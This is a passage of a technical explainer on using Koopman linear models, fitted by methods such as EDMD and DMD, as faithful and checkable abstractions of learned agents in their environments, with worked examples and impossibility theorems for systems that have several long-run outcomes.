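# Koopman linear models as verifiable abstractions of learned agents and their environments

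## What is a Koopman model of an agent in its environment, and when is it a verifiable abstraction?

Koopman models are linear models of nonlinear systems. In a linear system, doubling the initial state doubles every later state, and engineers have general methods for computing where the system will be after a thousand steps, whether it settles down, and how to steer it. Nonlinear systems have no comparable theory. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (Colbrook, 2023), a review of the field, describes our knowledge of nonlinear dynamics across the whole state space as mostly qualitative. The Koopman approach tracks a list of functions of the state rather than the state alone. With a good list, those functions evolve linearly, or nearly so, and the linear methods apply. Roboticists already build such models for drones, legged machines and soft robots (Shi, Haseli and colleagues,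 2024, *Koopman Operators in Robot Learning*).

Learned agents are an obvious place to try this. An agent acts by a policy, which is the rule, nowadays often a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The environment has a state x, and an action u moves it to the next state x' = f(x, u). If the policy is p, then u = p(x), and the two together form a single system:

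x' = f(x, p(x)).

This equation describes the closed loop, which is the environment together with the policy that acts in it. We write F(x) for its right-hand side. Even when f is a few lines of textbook physics, F contains the whole network, and nobody can tell from inspecting a million weights what state the loop will be in after 500 steps. Simulation gives the answer for one starting state at a time, but a safety question is usually about all the infinitely many starting states in some region.

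The setup assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A policy with memory fits if x includes the contents of the memory. A policy that picks its actions at random also fits, with a small change in meaning described below.

### The Koopman operator

An observable is a function g that assigns a number to each state, such as a robot's height or its distance from a wall. The Koopman operator K turns an observable into another observable:

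(Kg)(x) = g(f(x, p(x))) = g(F(x)).

Kg evaluated at the current state x is g(F(x)), the value g will have one step later. K acts on functions rather than states, so it can be linear even when F is not. For any observables g and h and numbers a and b, K(ag + bh) evaluated at x is ag(F(x)) + bh(F(x)), which equals a(Kg)(x) + b(Kh)(x). This holds for any F.

K is linear, but it is generally infinite-dimensional because the functions on a state space form an infinite-dimensional space. As Colbrook stresses, K also depends on the space of functions it acts on, not just on the dynamics. If the loop is random, (Kg)(x) becomes the expected value of g at the next step given the current state x, and K is still linear.

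Koopman (1931), in *Hamiltonian Systems and Transformations in Hilbert Space*, introduced the operator for the energy-conserving systems of classical mechanics. His definition, which Barandes (2025) reproduces in *The History of Hilbert-Space Formulations of Classical Physics*, is the same composition as above, the function evaluated at the later state. Koopman and John von Neumann extended the theory in 1932. Its first main use was in ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages, and people began to compute with it from data only in the 2000s.

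### A small closed loop that becomes exactly linear

Consider an environment with two state variables and one action:

x1' = 0.9 x1
x2' = 1.2 x2 + u + x1²

Left alone, x2 grows by a fifth at every step, with a push from x1² on top. Let the policy be u = −0.7 x2, which pulls x2 back towards zero. The closed loop is then

x1' = 0.9 x1
x2' = 0.5 x2 + x1²

and it is nonlinear. From (1, 0) the next x2 is 1, while from (2, 0) it is 4.

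Now apply K to a few observables. K sends x1 to 0.9 x1. It sends x2 to 0.5 x2 + x1², which brings in a new function, x1². And it sends x1² to (0.9 x1)² = 0.81 x1², which brings in nothing new. The three functions x1, x2 and x1² are therefore enough. Their linear combinations form an invariant subspace, meaning a set of observables that K maps into itself. The list of observables is the dictionary, and the vector of their values at a given state is the lifted state, written z. Here z = (x1, x2, x1²), and one step of the closed loop is one matrix multiplication:

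```
| x1'    |   | 0.9   0     0    |   | x1  |
| x2'    | = | 0     0.5   1    | × | x2  |
| (x1')² |   | 0     0     0.81 |   | x1² |
```

If the system starts at x1 = 2, x2 = 1, then z = (2, 1, 4). The first multiplication gives (1.8, 4.5, 3.24), and the second gives (1.62, 5.49, 2.6244). The original equations give the same numbers, with x2 going from 1 to 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 and then to 2.25 + 3.24 = 5.49. The third entry remains the square of the first (1.62² = 2.6244). The linear model is exact at every state and every step.

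Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015) studied the family this example belongs to in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, and our example differs from one of their maps only in the scale of x2. If we also tracked x2², K would map it to 0.25 x2² + x1² x2 + x1⁴, and the dictionary would need two more functions to close again. For most systems, the dictionary never closes, however many functions we add. Even in this example, a limit on the size of the action would break the closure of the original three observables. Conradie, Boullé and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning*, call useful finite invariant subspaces "exceedingly rare" in practice.

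### Fitting the matrix from recorded transitions

We found the matrix above by algebra. With a neural network in the loop, that is usually not possible, and the matrix has to be estimated from data. *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) introduced the standard method, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD). EDMD needs a dictionary and a set of recorded transitions, which are pairs of a state x and its successor y = F(x).

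Write ψ(x) for the lifted state at x. If the dictionary spanned an invariant subspace, there would be a matrix A with ψ(y) = Aψ(x) for every transition. Usually there is no such matrix, so a remainder is left over:

ψ(y) = Aψ(x) + r(x).

EDMD picks the A that minimizes the sum of the squared remainders over all M recorded transitions. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives AG = H, where G is the sum of ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ and H is the sum of ψ(y)ψ(x)ᵀ over the same transitions. Hence A = HG⁺, where G⁺ is the inverse of G, or the pseudoinverse if G has no inverse. Each row of A contains the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression that predicts the next value of one observable from the current values of all of them.

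This makes fitting much easier than training a network. Williams and colleagues point out that a least-squares problem has no isolated local minima where a search could get stuck. G and H have one row per dictionary member, however many transitions there are. The transitions can come from separate runs. If the loop is random, the same code works unchanged, and its output approximates the expected-value version of K.

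In the running example, three transitions are enough to determine A. The starting states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0) lift to (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 4), and their successors lift to (0.9, 1, 0.81), (0, 0.5, 0) and (1.8, 4, 3.24). The second lifted successor is the middle column of A. Subtracting twice the first transition from the third shows that A maps (0, 0, 2) to (0, 2, 1.62), so the last column is (0, 1, 0.81). Subtracting this column from the first lifted successor gives the first column, (0.9, 0, 0). These columns form the matrix we wrote down by hand.

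Dynamic mode decomposition, or DMD, is the older method, which Peter Schmid developed for fluid flows in the late 2000s; in 2009 Clarence Rowley and colleagues connected it with the Koopman operator. In modern terms it is EDMD with the state variables themselves as the dictionary. On the same three transitions, with only x1 and x2 to work with, DMD has to explain x1² by a multiple of x1. The least-squares answer is

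x1' = 0.9 x1
x2' = 1.8 x1 + 0.5 x2.

How good is this? It depends very much on where one starts.

| Start (x1, x2) | True x2 after 1 and 2 steps | EDMD with x1² | DMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4.5, 5.49 | 4.5, 5.49 | 4.1, 5.29 |
| (−2, 1) | 4.5, 5.49 | 4.5, 5.49 | −3.1, −4.79 |

None of the recorded starts had a negative x1, and the DMD model's x1 term has the wrong sign there. More data would not fix the model. If the transitions were spread evenly over a square around the origin, the contributions from positive and negative x1 would cancel, the fitted coefficient on x1 would go to zero, and the model would become x2' = 0.5 x2, which is wrong by x1² everywhere. This is projection error, which remains even with unlimited data because the dictionary does not span an invariant subspace. Estimation error comes from fitting to finite or noisy data, and more data reduces it.

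### Adding the action as an input

So far the model describes the loop with one particular policy inside it. One can also model the environment and leave the action open. *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, a 2014 paper, did this for DMD, with the aim of separating the system's internal dynamics from the effect of the control. Korda and Mezić (2016), in *Linear predictors for nonlinear dynamical systems*, did it with a dictionary. Their model has the form

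z' = Az + Bu,  x̂ = Cz,

where x̂ is the predicted state. The fit is again least squares, now over A and B together: choose them to minimise the sum of the squared lengths of ψ(x') − Aψ(x) − Bu over the recorded triples of state, action and next state. The matrix C reads the state back from the lifted state. In general it comes from another regression, of x on ψ(x). If the state variables are already in the dictionary, no regression is necessary, since C just picks out their entries and ignores the rest. This is the main practical reason for putting x itself in the dictionary, even though it makes an exact model harder to find.

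For the running environment the form with inputs is also exact:

```
| x1'    |   | 0.9   0     0    |   | x1  |   | 0 |
| x2'    | = | 0     1.2   1    | × | x2  | + | 1 | × u
| (x1')² |   | 0     0     0.81 |   | x1² |   | 0 |
```

Substituting u = −0.7 x2 changes the 1.2 to 0.5, which recovers the closed-loop matrix. Other policies also work if they are linear in z. For example, u = −0.7 x2 − x1² is nonlinear in the state but linear in the lifted state, and it cancels the squared term, leaving x2' = 0.5 x2. Brunton and colleagues used this approach on a similar continuous-time system, computing the optimal linear controller for the lifted model and applying it to the nonlinear system. The objective being minimised was about a third of its value under the controller derived from the usual linearisation around the fixed point.

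The model is exact only because the action is added to x2 and not x1. If u were added to x1 instead, the next value of x1² would be (0.9 x1 + u)² = 0.81 x1² + 1.8 x1u + u². The middle term is a product of state and action, so no choice of B can represent it. Bilinear models add such products.

In the exact model, the third entry of z remains the square of the first, but nothing in the arithmetic of an approximate model forces it to. After a few steps the third entry can differ from that square, and then z is no longer the lifted state of any real state. Reading the state back from z hides this mismatch. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, give it as a reason why predictions over many steps become unreliable when the dictionary is not invariant.

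### Which system is the model a model of?

It is easy to lose track of this, because the word "Koopman" turns up in papers about rather different objects.

A model of the closed loop has the form z' = Az. It includes the agent's policy network and describes what this agent does in this environment. Retraining the agent changes F, so there is no reason to expect the old A to still be right.

A model of the environment alone has the form z' = Az + Bu and contains no policy. The environment has no single Koopman operator, because its next state also depends on the action. Korda and Mezić define one by including the entire future sequence of actions in the state. Mezić and colleagues describe an alternative in which each fixed action has its own Koopman operator and the environment corresponds to the whole family. With either approach, one can combine the fitted model with different policies.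 But if the policy p is a neural network, the combined model z' = Az + Bp(Cz) is nonlinear, so a linear model of the environment does not by itself give a linear model of the agent in it.

Researchers also apply Koopman methods to neural networks themselves, for instance to prune them, as Mezić and colleagues discuss. A Koopman model of a network's internals takes the activations as its state and, for example, the passage from one layer to the next as its time step. Such a model might help explain how a policy computes an action, but it does not include the environment's response, so we cannot use it to determine whether a robot will hit a wall. That requires a model of the closed loop, or a model of the environment combined with the policy.

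### Faithful and checkable

An abstraction is a simpler model that people use in place of a system to answer questions about it. To rely on the answers, people need the model to meet two separate requirements. It must be faithful, meaning that its error against the real system has a known bound for a specified set of states and time horizon. It must also be checkable, meaning that an algorithm can decide in practical time whether the model has the property of interest.

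The exact model of the running example meets both. Suppose the loop can start anywhere with x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1, and the question is how large x2 can get. Multiplying the matrix by itself k times gives x2 after k steps as

0.5ᵏ × (starting x2) + [(0.81ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ) / 0.31] × (starting x1²).

Both coefficients are positive, so x2 is largest at every step when it starts from the largest allowed values of x2 and x1², which are 1 and 4. From that start, x2 rises to 4.5 and then 5.49, falls to 5.37, and continues to decline towards zero. So x2 never exceeds 5.49 from any allowed start, which simulated runs could not prove because there are infinitely many starts.

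The DMD model is just as easy to check, but a property proved for it can be false in the real loop. If x1 starts between −2 and −1 and x2 between −1 and 1, then in the DMD model x1 stays negative and only ever pulls x2 down, so a one-line proof shows that x2 never exceeds 1. A verification tool applied to this model would return "safe" without warning, even though in the real loop the start (−2, 1) leads to x2 = 4.5 one step later.

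Whether this model is faithful depends on the states and the horizon, so a claim that it is faithful means little without the region, the number of steps and the error bound. For one step, and for x1 between 0 and 2, the DMD model's error in x2 is at most 0.81, which may be good enough if the property has a margin of 1. At x1 = −2 the error is 7.6, well above that margin.

A good fit does not supply that bound, because least squares minimizes the average squared error over the states in the data, and a trained agent's data comes mostly from the states it usually visits. The states that matter for safety are often ones it rarely visits. Shi and colleagues observe that most practical methods for choosing a dictionary in robotics lack a rigorous convergence analysis. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2025) say in *An overview of Koopman-based control* that a guarantee about the real closed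 loop has to account for the model's approximation error.

The horizon matters as much as the region. Korda and Mezić say that in general one cannot expect a linear model to track a nonlinear system for all future times. Their controller can tolerate this because it measures the real state and replans at each step, so errors have little time to build up. Someone verifying 500 steps in advance has no new measurements and must carry the error of each step into the next.

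A model can also be accurate but too complex to analyse. The closed loop's own equations, with the full network written out, are an example, since they have no error. The full Koopman operator is also exact for every observable it acts on, but it is generally too large to write down. A practical model therefore usually trades some accuracy for a smaller matrix. Adding observables can improve accuracy, though it doesn't always, and the dictionary grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a state with ten variables, there are 1,001 monomials up to degree four (products of powers of the state variables, including the constant). For fifty variables, which is not many for a robot with a few limbs, there are 316,251, and the matrix A has about 100 billion entries.

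## Can a finite linear model ever be exact?

The three-observable model in the running example is exact, but that closed loop is simple because it settles at the origin from every starting state. A trained agent's closed loop may cycle forever, or reach its goal from one starting state and fail from another. Whether an exact finite model exists depends largely on how many of these long-run outcomes the region of interest contains.

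A linear immersion is a map ψ from states to lists of n numbers, together with an n × n matrix A, such that

ψ(F(x)) = Aψ(x)

for every state x in the region. Taking a step and then lifting gives the same result as lifting and then multiplying by A, so the remainder r(x) from the EDMD fit is zero everywhere. This is easy to achieve if we ask for nothing else. A constant function satisfies it for every system, with A = 1, and tells us nothing. So we also want ψ to be one-to-one, meaning that two different states never share a lifted state. A stricter requirement is that a matrix C recovers the state, x = Cz, as it does whenever the state variables are in the dictionary.

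Some strongly nonlinear systems pass the one-to-one test. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, give an example in the plane, in continuous time. In polar coordinates, the radius r changes at the rate r − r³ and the angle θ grows at the rate 1. Every trajectory that starts away from the origin spirals onto the circle r = 1 and goes round it forever. No linear system has an isolated cycle like this, because doubling a periodic trajectory of a linear system gives another periodic trajectory. Still, the lifted state

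z = (cos θ, sin θ, 1/r² − 1)

evolves linearly. The first two entries rotate at constant speed. The third decays exponentially, because the rate of change of 1/r² is −2(r − r³)/r³ = −2(1/r² − 1). From r = 0.1 the third entry starts at 99, and after 3 time units it is 99e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.245, which gives r ≈ 0.90. If we sample the system at regular intervals, each step is one multiplication by a fixed 3 × 3 matrix. The linear system does have cycles of every radius, but the first two entries of z always lie on the unit circle, so no real state lifts to any of the others.

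The model leaves out one state, the origin, where 1/r² is infinite. The origin is an equilibrium, so a trajectory that starts there behaves differently in the long run from all the others.

### Why a second outcome breaks the model

The omega-limit set of a trajectory is the set of states that it keeps approaching in the long run, such as an equilibrium or a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about regions with several of them. It has four conditions:

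- The region is path-connected, so a continuous path inside it joins any two of its states, and trajectories that start in the region stay there.
- The map ψ is continuous.
- Every trajectory is precompact, which for a closed region in ordinary space just means that it stays bounded.
- The region contains at most countably many omega-limit sets.

Under these conditions, every linear immersion maps all omega-limit sets to the same set of lifted states. If there are two or more omega-limit sets, ψ cannot be one-to-one. The planar example therefore has no exact one-to-one model with continuous observables once we include the origin.

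The running example runs into the same problem as soon as its policy has a limited range. Suppose the action must lie between −1 and 1, so that the policy picks −0.7 x2 when it can and the nearest allowed value otherwise. On the line x1 = 0 the closed loop becomes

x2' = 0.5 x2 when x2 is between −10/7 and 10/7,
x2' = 1.2 x2 − 1 when x2 is above 10/7,
x2' = 1.2 x2 + 1 when x2 is below −10/7.

The loop now has three equilibria, at 0, 5 and −5. If the goal is to reach 0, 5 is a boundary between success and failure. When x2 starts at 4.9, its next value is 4.88, and it eventually returns to 0. When it starts at 5.1, its next value is 5.12, and it grows without limit because the strongest allowed action is too weak to stop it.

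Liu and colleagues work in continuous time, but the core of their proof also applies to this discrete example. Suppose ψ is continuous and exact on the interval from −5 to 5, and write z₀ for ψ(0). Since 0 is an equilibrium, Az₀ = z₀. Every trajectory that starts at an x strictly between −5 and 5 converges to 0, so by continuity Aᵏψ(x) tends to z₀ as k grows, and Aᵏ(ψ(x) − z₀) tends to zero. The vectors v for which Aᵏv tends to zero form a linear subspace, because sums and multiples of such vectors have the same property. Every subspace of a finite-dimensional space is closed, so it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members.

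As x approaches 5 from below, the vectors ψ(x) − z₀ stay in this subspace, so their limit ψ(5) − z₀ lies in it too, and Aᵏψ(5) must tend to z₀ as k grows. But 5 is also an equilibrium, so Aᵏψ(5) = ψ(5) for every k. Hence ψ(5) = ψ(0), and the model represents the goal and the edge of failure by the same vector.

The contradiction arises because the points that converge to a given equilibrium form a closed set in the linear system but not in the real loop, where every state just below 5 goes to 0 while 5 itself stays put. When there are many omega-limit sets, the general proof divides the region into basins, each made up of the states that share an omega-limit set. ψ maps each basin into a closed set, and any two of these closed sets are either identical or disjoint. The proof then uses the fact that a path-connected set cannot be a union of countably many disjoint closed pieces unless there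 is only one piece.

For this loop an even stronger conclusion holds, that the only continuous exact models on [−5, 5] are constant. Bakker, Ramachandran and Rosenthal (2020), in *Learning Bounded Koopman Observables*, show that if a continuous observable grows or decays exponentially along trajectories, it must be zero on any trajectory that stays bounded both forwards and backwards in time. Running the loop backwards from x2 = 3 leads towards 5, so the whole past of this state is bounded. But ψ(3) − z₀ lies in the subspace of shrinking vectors, and a non-zero vector there would have to grow without limit as we go back in time. So ψ(3) = z₀, and the same holds for every other state in the interval.

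A larger region doesn't help, because a map that is exact on a region is also exact on any part of it that trajectories never leave. The segment from −5 to 5 on x1 = 0 is such a part.

Clipping changes the policy but not the environment, so the environment's model, z' = Az + Bu, is still exact for any action, clipped or not. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (Shang, Haseli and colleagues, 2026) works out which environments have such a model. After an invertible change of coordinates, the environment must split into two parts. The first is unaffected by the second or by the action, and contains all the nonlinearity. The second is linear in its own variables and in the action, with extra terms that depend only on the first part. The environment in the running example already has this form, with x1 as the first part and x2 as the second. For the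 dictionary to be finite, the first part must also have a finite exact model whose observables can express the extra terms.

The condition is restrictive because a linear model makes every future state a linear function of the actions, plus a term that doesn't involve them. If the action entered x1 instead, x2 two steps later would contain u², and no dictionary, even an infinite one, could make the linear model exact. Shang and colleagues give a symbolic procedure that tests for the required structure, so a modeller who has the equations can check whether a better dictionary could in principle remove the error.

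### How the dispute went

The conditions of the theorem look fussy, but each is there because somebody found, or could easily find, an exact model without it.

An early, simpler claim by Brunton and colleagues was that no finite dictionary containing the state variables can be exact for any system with more than one fixed point, because a finite-dimensional linear system has only one. But a matrix with eigenvalue 1 has at least a whole line of fixed points. A one-to-one ψ could in principle map each equilibrium to a different point on that line, as long as no other state was mapped to the line. Others repeated the claim, often without requiring that the dictionary contain the state variables.

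Bakker, Nowak and Rosenthal (2019), in *Learning Koopman Operators for Systems with Isolated Critical Points*, disproved it with an explicit counterexample, a one-dimensional system with three equilibria. Their observables are discontinuous. The clipped loop has a model of the same kind. For x2 strictly between −5 and 5, count the steps k until x2 is between −10/7 and 10/7, and let φ be 2ᵏ times the value of x2 at that moment. Each step of the loop halves φ. Add a label c that is 0 inside the interval, 1 at x2 = 5 and −1 at x2 = −5, and set φ to 0 at both endpoints. The lifted state (φ, c) then obeys

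φ' = 0.5 φ,  c' = c,

and it is different for every state in [−5, 5]. The cost shows up near the edge:

| x2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 1 | 13.6 | 181 | about 1.2 million | 0 |

Exact models of systems with several equilibria can be smooth, although it had seemed plausible that they must jump at the basin boundaries. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023) constructed an example in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*. They began with a linear system in three dimensions in which x changes at the rate y, y changes at the rate x, and z stays constant. Each horizontal plane has one equilibrium, and the other trajectories in it lie on hyperbolas and straight lines. They took the planes z = 0 and z = 1, cut the same quadrant out of both, and joined the planes through the gap with a smooth curved sheet made of whole trajectories.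 The resulting surface is a bent copy of the plane with exactly two equilibria. The motion on this surface is a nonlinear planar system with an exact smooth linear model in three dimensions. A further construction in 20 dimensions also makes the state a linear readout, which refutes the original claim of Brunton and colleagues.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues does not apply to this example because it has unbounded trajectories. Both equilibria are saddles, and almost every trajectory goes to infinity. The theorem also does not apply to a rotating sphere, which violates the requirement of countably many omega-limit sets. Its two poles are isolated equilibria, but every circle of latitude is a separate omega-limit set. The rotation is already a linear map of three-dimensional space. Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023) use the rotating sphere in *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* to correct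 the same mistaken claim.

They also prove an impossibility result that doesn't need bounded trajectories. If a connected state space contains a compact attractor whose basin is not the whole space, no continuous one-to-one linear immersion exists. The saddle example is consistent with this because it has no attractor. For agents, this is probably the more useful of the two theorems, because an agent very often reaches a goal from some starts but not from others, and the theorem then rules out an exact model even if some trajectories are unbounded.

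### What remains possible inside one basin

Kvalheim and Arathoon also prove that, for continuous-time systems, the basin of a single stable equilibrium always has an exact finite linear model with continuous, one-to-one observables. They show that the vector of observables in any such model must go to infinity at the edge of the basin. In the clipped loop, φ alone is a model of this kind on the open interval between −5 and 5, with the 1 × 1 matrix 0.5, and it goes to infinity at both ends.

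A single attractor does not always guarantee an exact model, though. For an attracting cycle, an exact model also requires every trajectory to converge to a particular trajectory on the cycle. Kvalheim and Arathoon give an example in which the radius r changes at the rate −(r − 1)³ and the angle θ at the rate r. Trajectories approach the circle r = 1 so slowly that their angle keeps drifting relative to any trajectory on the circle, so no exact one-to-one model exists.

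These are existence theorems, and they don't give us the observables. To evaluate φ, we have to simulate the closed loop until it comes close to the goal, which is the work the model was supposed to save. But the theorems do help us choose a region to model. On the interval from −4 to 4, which the clipped loop never leaves once inside, φ stays between −181 and 181 and the model is exact. Closer to the edge, any continuous exact model needs ever larger numbers.

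### What happens to fitted models

Liu and colleagues show that the problem also affects models fitted to finite data, which only have to match the recorded transitions, once there are enough samples. Suppose a continuous ψ gives two omega-limit sets different images, and the sampled states gradually fill the region. Then, for every short enough sampling interval, some finite number of samples is enough to rule out ψ as a perfect fit. The candidates that still fit perfectly as samples are added give all the omega-limit sets the same image. This applies to both polynomial and neural-network dictionaries, since both are continuous.

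The result applies to perfect fits, and real fits have some error. An imperfect model can keep 0 and 5 apart in the lifted state, but then it must get the dynamics wrong somewhere. Suppose we fit DMD to the clipped loop on x1 = 0, with x2 as the only observable and transitions spread evenly from −5 to 5. Least squares gives x2' ≈ 0.908 x2. The one-step error at 5 is 0.46, but the model predicts that every start converges to the goal. From 5.1, it predicts about 0.74 after 20 steps, while the real value is about 8.8.

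### One model for each region

If one continuous model cannot cover several outcomes, we can use several models or add a label that separates the outcomes. In *Learning Global Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Breunung and Kogelbauer (2024) add a label coordinate that stays constant along each trajectory and identifies its region, much like c above. They tested this on a frictionless Duffing oscillator, in which a mass can swing in either of two wells or across both. A neural-network map from the labelled system to a linear oscillator kept the relative error below two percent. However, they had to work out the regions beforehand from the formula for the energy.

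An agent's basins are rarely known in advance. Shah and Cortés (2026), in *Learning the Omega-Limit Partition from Approximate Koopman Invariants*, developed a method that finds them from recorded transitions. They call it OPAL, for "Omega-limit Partitions from Approximate invariants Learned from data". It relies on the fact that an observable equal to 1 on one basin and 0 elsewhere never changes along a trajectory. The procedure runs as follows:

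1. Choose a dictionary that can approximate functions with sharp steps. For the Duffing test this was 500 narrow Gaussian bumps plus a constant.
2. Find the combinations of dictionary functions whose values change least from x to its successor y, relative to their size. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and the user keeps the solutions below a chosen tolerance.
3. Group the data points by the values of these nearly unchanging observables. This usually gives too many small cells.
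4. Discard cells with very few points. A sparse cell that straddles a boundary could link two basins in the next step.
5. Merge two cells if the data often move from one to the other in a single step, which never happens between true basins. Also merge them if their average observable values nearly coincide.
6. Leave points close to the remaining boundaries unassigned, as a safety margin.

The user then fits a separate EDMD model to each region. Each prediction uses only one model, because a trajectory that starts in a basin stays in it.

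Shah and Cortés prove that if the dictionary approximates the step function of each basin well enough, the nearly unchanging observables always separate points with different outcomes, except in a small set of states. These observables may also split one basin into several cells, which the merging step is meant to recombine.

The main test was a damped Duffing oscillator with stable equilibria at −1 and 1. The data came from 500 simulated trajectories of 100 steps each. The margin removed 1.8 percent of the training data. The regional models and the single global model used the same kind of dictionary, made up of 100 Gaussian bumps and polynomials up to degree six. A second test used a system with two stable cycles. The table gives the mean relative error of the predicted state on validation trajectories whose starting points OPAL had classified correctly.

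| System | Model | Step 50 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing | Regional | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Duffing | Single global | 0.100 | 0.255 |
| Two cycles | Regional | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Two cycles | Single global | 0.071 | 0.118 |

The global model's error grows with the horizon, which Shah and Cortés attribute to fitting one model to two different outcomes. The regional errors are smaller at step 300 than at step 50.

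Without the margin, OPAL still classified 99.86 percent of the Duffing validation data correctly. But the misassigned 0.14 percent gave one region's matrix an unstable mode, and 24 of 50 predicted trajectories diverged even though their starting points were in the right region. In the two-cycle system, removing the margin only raised the error at step 300 from 0.0045 to 0.0061. A classification score near 100 percent is therefore poor evidence that the regional models are usable over long horizons.

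The margin is a problem for safety work because it leaves states near a basin boundary without a model, and a small disturbance there can determine whether the system succeeds or fails. The reported errors are averages over 47 trajectories in the Duffing system and 97 in the second system, so they don't bound the error at any particular state. Shah and Cortés tuned the thresholds by hand on two-dimensional examples, and they list a performance guarantee for the full algorithm as an open problem.

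## How are the observables chosen, and how can a choice be tested?

An exact dictionary is rarely available, so a modeller picks observables from a standard family, fits the matrix, and then must test how far the dictionary is from spanning an invariant subspace. Choosing the observables still involves a lot of guesswork. Methods for testing the choice are better developed, because a measure now exists that needs only the recorded transitions.

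### Polynomials, bumps and cosines

Bakker and colleagues name polynomials and radial basis functions as common choices. Polynomials suit smooth dynamics on a bounded region, but they become numerous in high dimensions, and nonlinear dynamics raise their degree. If F is quadratic, K turns a polynomial of degree d into one of degree up to 2d, so it usually maps the highest-degree polynomials in the dictionary outside the dictionary's span. Polynomials also approximate kinks poorly, and a policy has a kink wherever its action hits a limit.

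A radial basis function is a bump whose value depends only on the distance from a centre c, for example exp(−s‖x − c‖²). Using bumps assumes that nearby states have similar futures, and the user chooses s to set how close counts as nearby. Bumps can approximate a kink if enough of them sit near it, but covering a region takes many bumps. With ten centres along each axis, two state variables need 100 bumps and six need a million. Far from all the centres, every bump is close to zero, so different states have nearly the same lifted state.

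Random Fourier features are cosines, cos(w·x + b), with the frequencies w and shifts b drawn at random. The user can choose how many to draw regardless of the state's dimension. Their values stay between −1 and 1 and their slope is at most the length of w, which makes them easier to bound over a set of states. However, different draws give different models, and the distribution of w fixes a length scale that may not suit the system.

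### Kernels and time delays

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar states x and y are. Kernel EDMD uses the similarity to each recorded state as an observable. The fit requires only the kernel's values between recorded states and their successors, so the amount of computation depends on the number of transitions and hardly at all on the dimension of the state. With 10,000 transitions, the matrix of these values has 100 million entries unless the user compresses it. Random Fourier features are one way to approximate a kernel with less computation.

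Each kernel defines an infinite-dimensional space of functions. *Error bounds for kernel-based approximations of the Koopman operator* (2023) bounds the full error of the fit, assuming that K maps this space into itself. This assumption is weaker than requiring a finite dictionary to be closed under K, but a policy with kinks can still violate it if the space contains only smooth functions. Kernels have an advantage for safety work because, as Conradie and colleagues point out, a small error in the norm of a kernel space implies a small error at every state, whereas a small average squared error does not.

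Time delays use past values of a measurement g as observables, so the lifted state is a run of consecutive values of g. In Koopman terms, the dictionary is g, Kg, K²g and so on, evaluated at the oldest state in the window. This is the natural choice when the full state can't be observed, and it assumes that a short history determines the future. The user must choose the length of the history. A verifier then needs a set of starting histories, whereas other dictionaries need only a set of starting states. Many combinations of past values can never occur under a given policy.

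### Learned encoders

An autoencoder learns its dictionary. One network, the encoder, maps the state x to the lifted state z, and a second, the decoder, maps z back to x. Training adjusts both, along with the matrix A. Estornell, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Framework for Efficient Koopman Operator Learning*, write out the three usual loss terms, where xₖ is the state at step k:

- Reconstruction, ‖xₖ − dec(enc(xₖ))‖², penalises an encoding from which the decoder cannot recover the state.
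- Latent consistency, ‖enc(xₖ₊ₜ) − Aᵗ enc(xₖ)‖², penalises lifted states that do not evolve linearly over t steps.
- Multi-step prediction, ‖xₖ₊ₜ − dec(Aᵗ enc(xₖ))‖², penalises errors in the predicted state itself.

A useless model can score well on some of these measures. An encoder that copies the state reconstructs it perfectly, whatever the dynamics, and an encoder that sends every state to zero has zero latent-consistency loss. In their work on walking robots, *Continual Learning and Lifting of Koopman Dynamics for Linear Control*, Li, Abuduweili and colleagues (2024) identify this second, degenerate case and avoid it by including the state itself in z alongside the learned observables. The learned observables can still collapse to zero, which reduces the model to plain DMD.

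Rescaling the embedding can also lower the latent-consistency loss without improving the model. If the encoder's output is multiplied by 0.01 and the decoder undoes the scaling, every prediction stays the same, but the loss falls by a factor of 10,000. *Control-aware Learning of Koopman Embedding Models* (2022) notes that rescaling an embedding in this way changes its error bounds although the model is essentially the same.

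Dividing by the size of the lifted state doesn't fully fix this. *Temporal Forward–Backward Consistency, Not Residual Error, Measures the Prediction Accuracy* (Haseli and Cortés, 2023) gives a counterexample using the system x' = 0.5x and the dictionary (x, x + α(x³ − x²)). The dictionary spans the same subspace for every non-zero α, so the predictions are also the same. But as α shrinks, the second observable approaches x, which the model predicts perfectly, so both the residual and the relative residual go to zero even though the subspace is no closer to invariant.

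The multi-step prediction loss detects a fully collapsed encoder, because no decoder can recover different states from the same z. It penalizes poor models less at long horizons if the policy brings the state close to the goal. The running example starts at (2, 1) and is at about (0.24, 0.19) after 20 steps, so a model that always predicts the goal has a fairly small error on the late steps. Li and colleagues use a discounted loss, which gives the early steps more weight.

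Some encoders are paired with lifted dynamics that are not linear. In an earlier design by Bethany Lusch and colleagues, which Estornell and colleagues build on, an extra network computes the eigenvalues of A from the current lifted state. This suits a pendulum, whose frequency depends on its energy. But A then changes from state to state, so the checks available for a fixed matrix no longer apply.

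Estornell and colleagues also choose the number of latent dimensions before training, by solving a convex optimisation problem. For a three-variable model of flow past a cylinder, the solution had one more real eigenvalue than the original design. Adding this eigenvalue alone reduced the one-step squared error from 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, and starting training from the optimised eigenvalues reduced it further to 6.1 × 10⁻⁶.

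### Why not just use a bigger dictionary?

More observables can reduce projection error, but they need more data. Li and colleagues derive an error bound for n observables and m samples that is, up to constants,

√(ln n / m) + 1/n^(a − 1/2),

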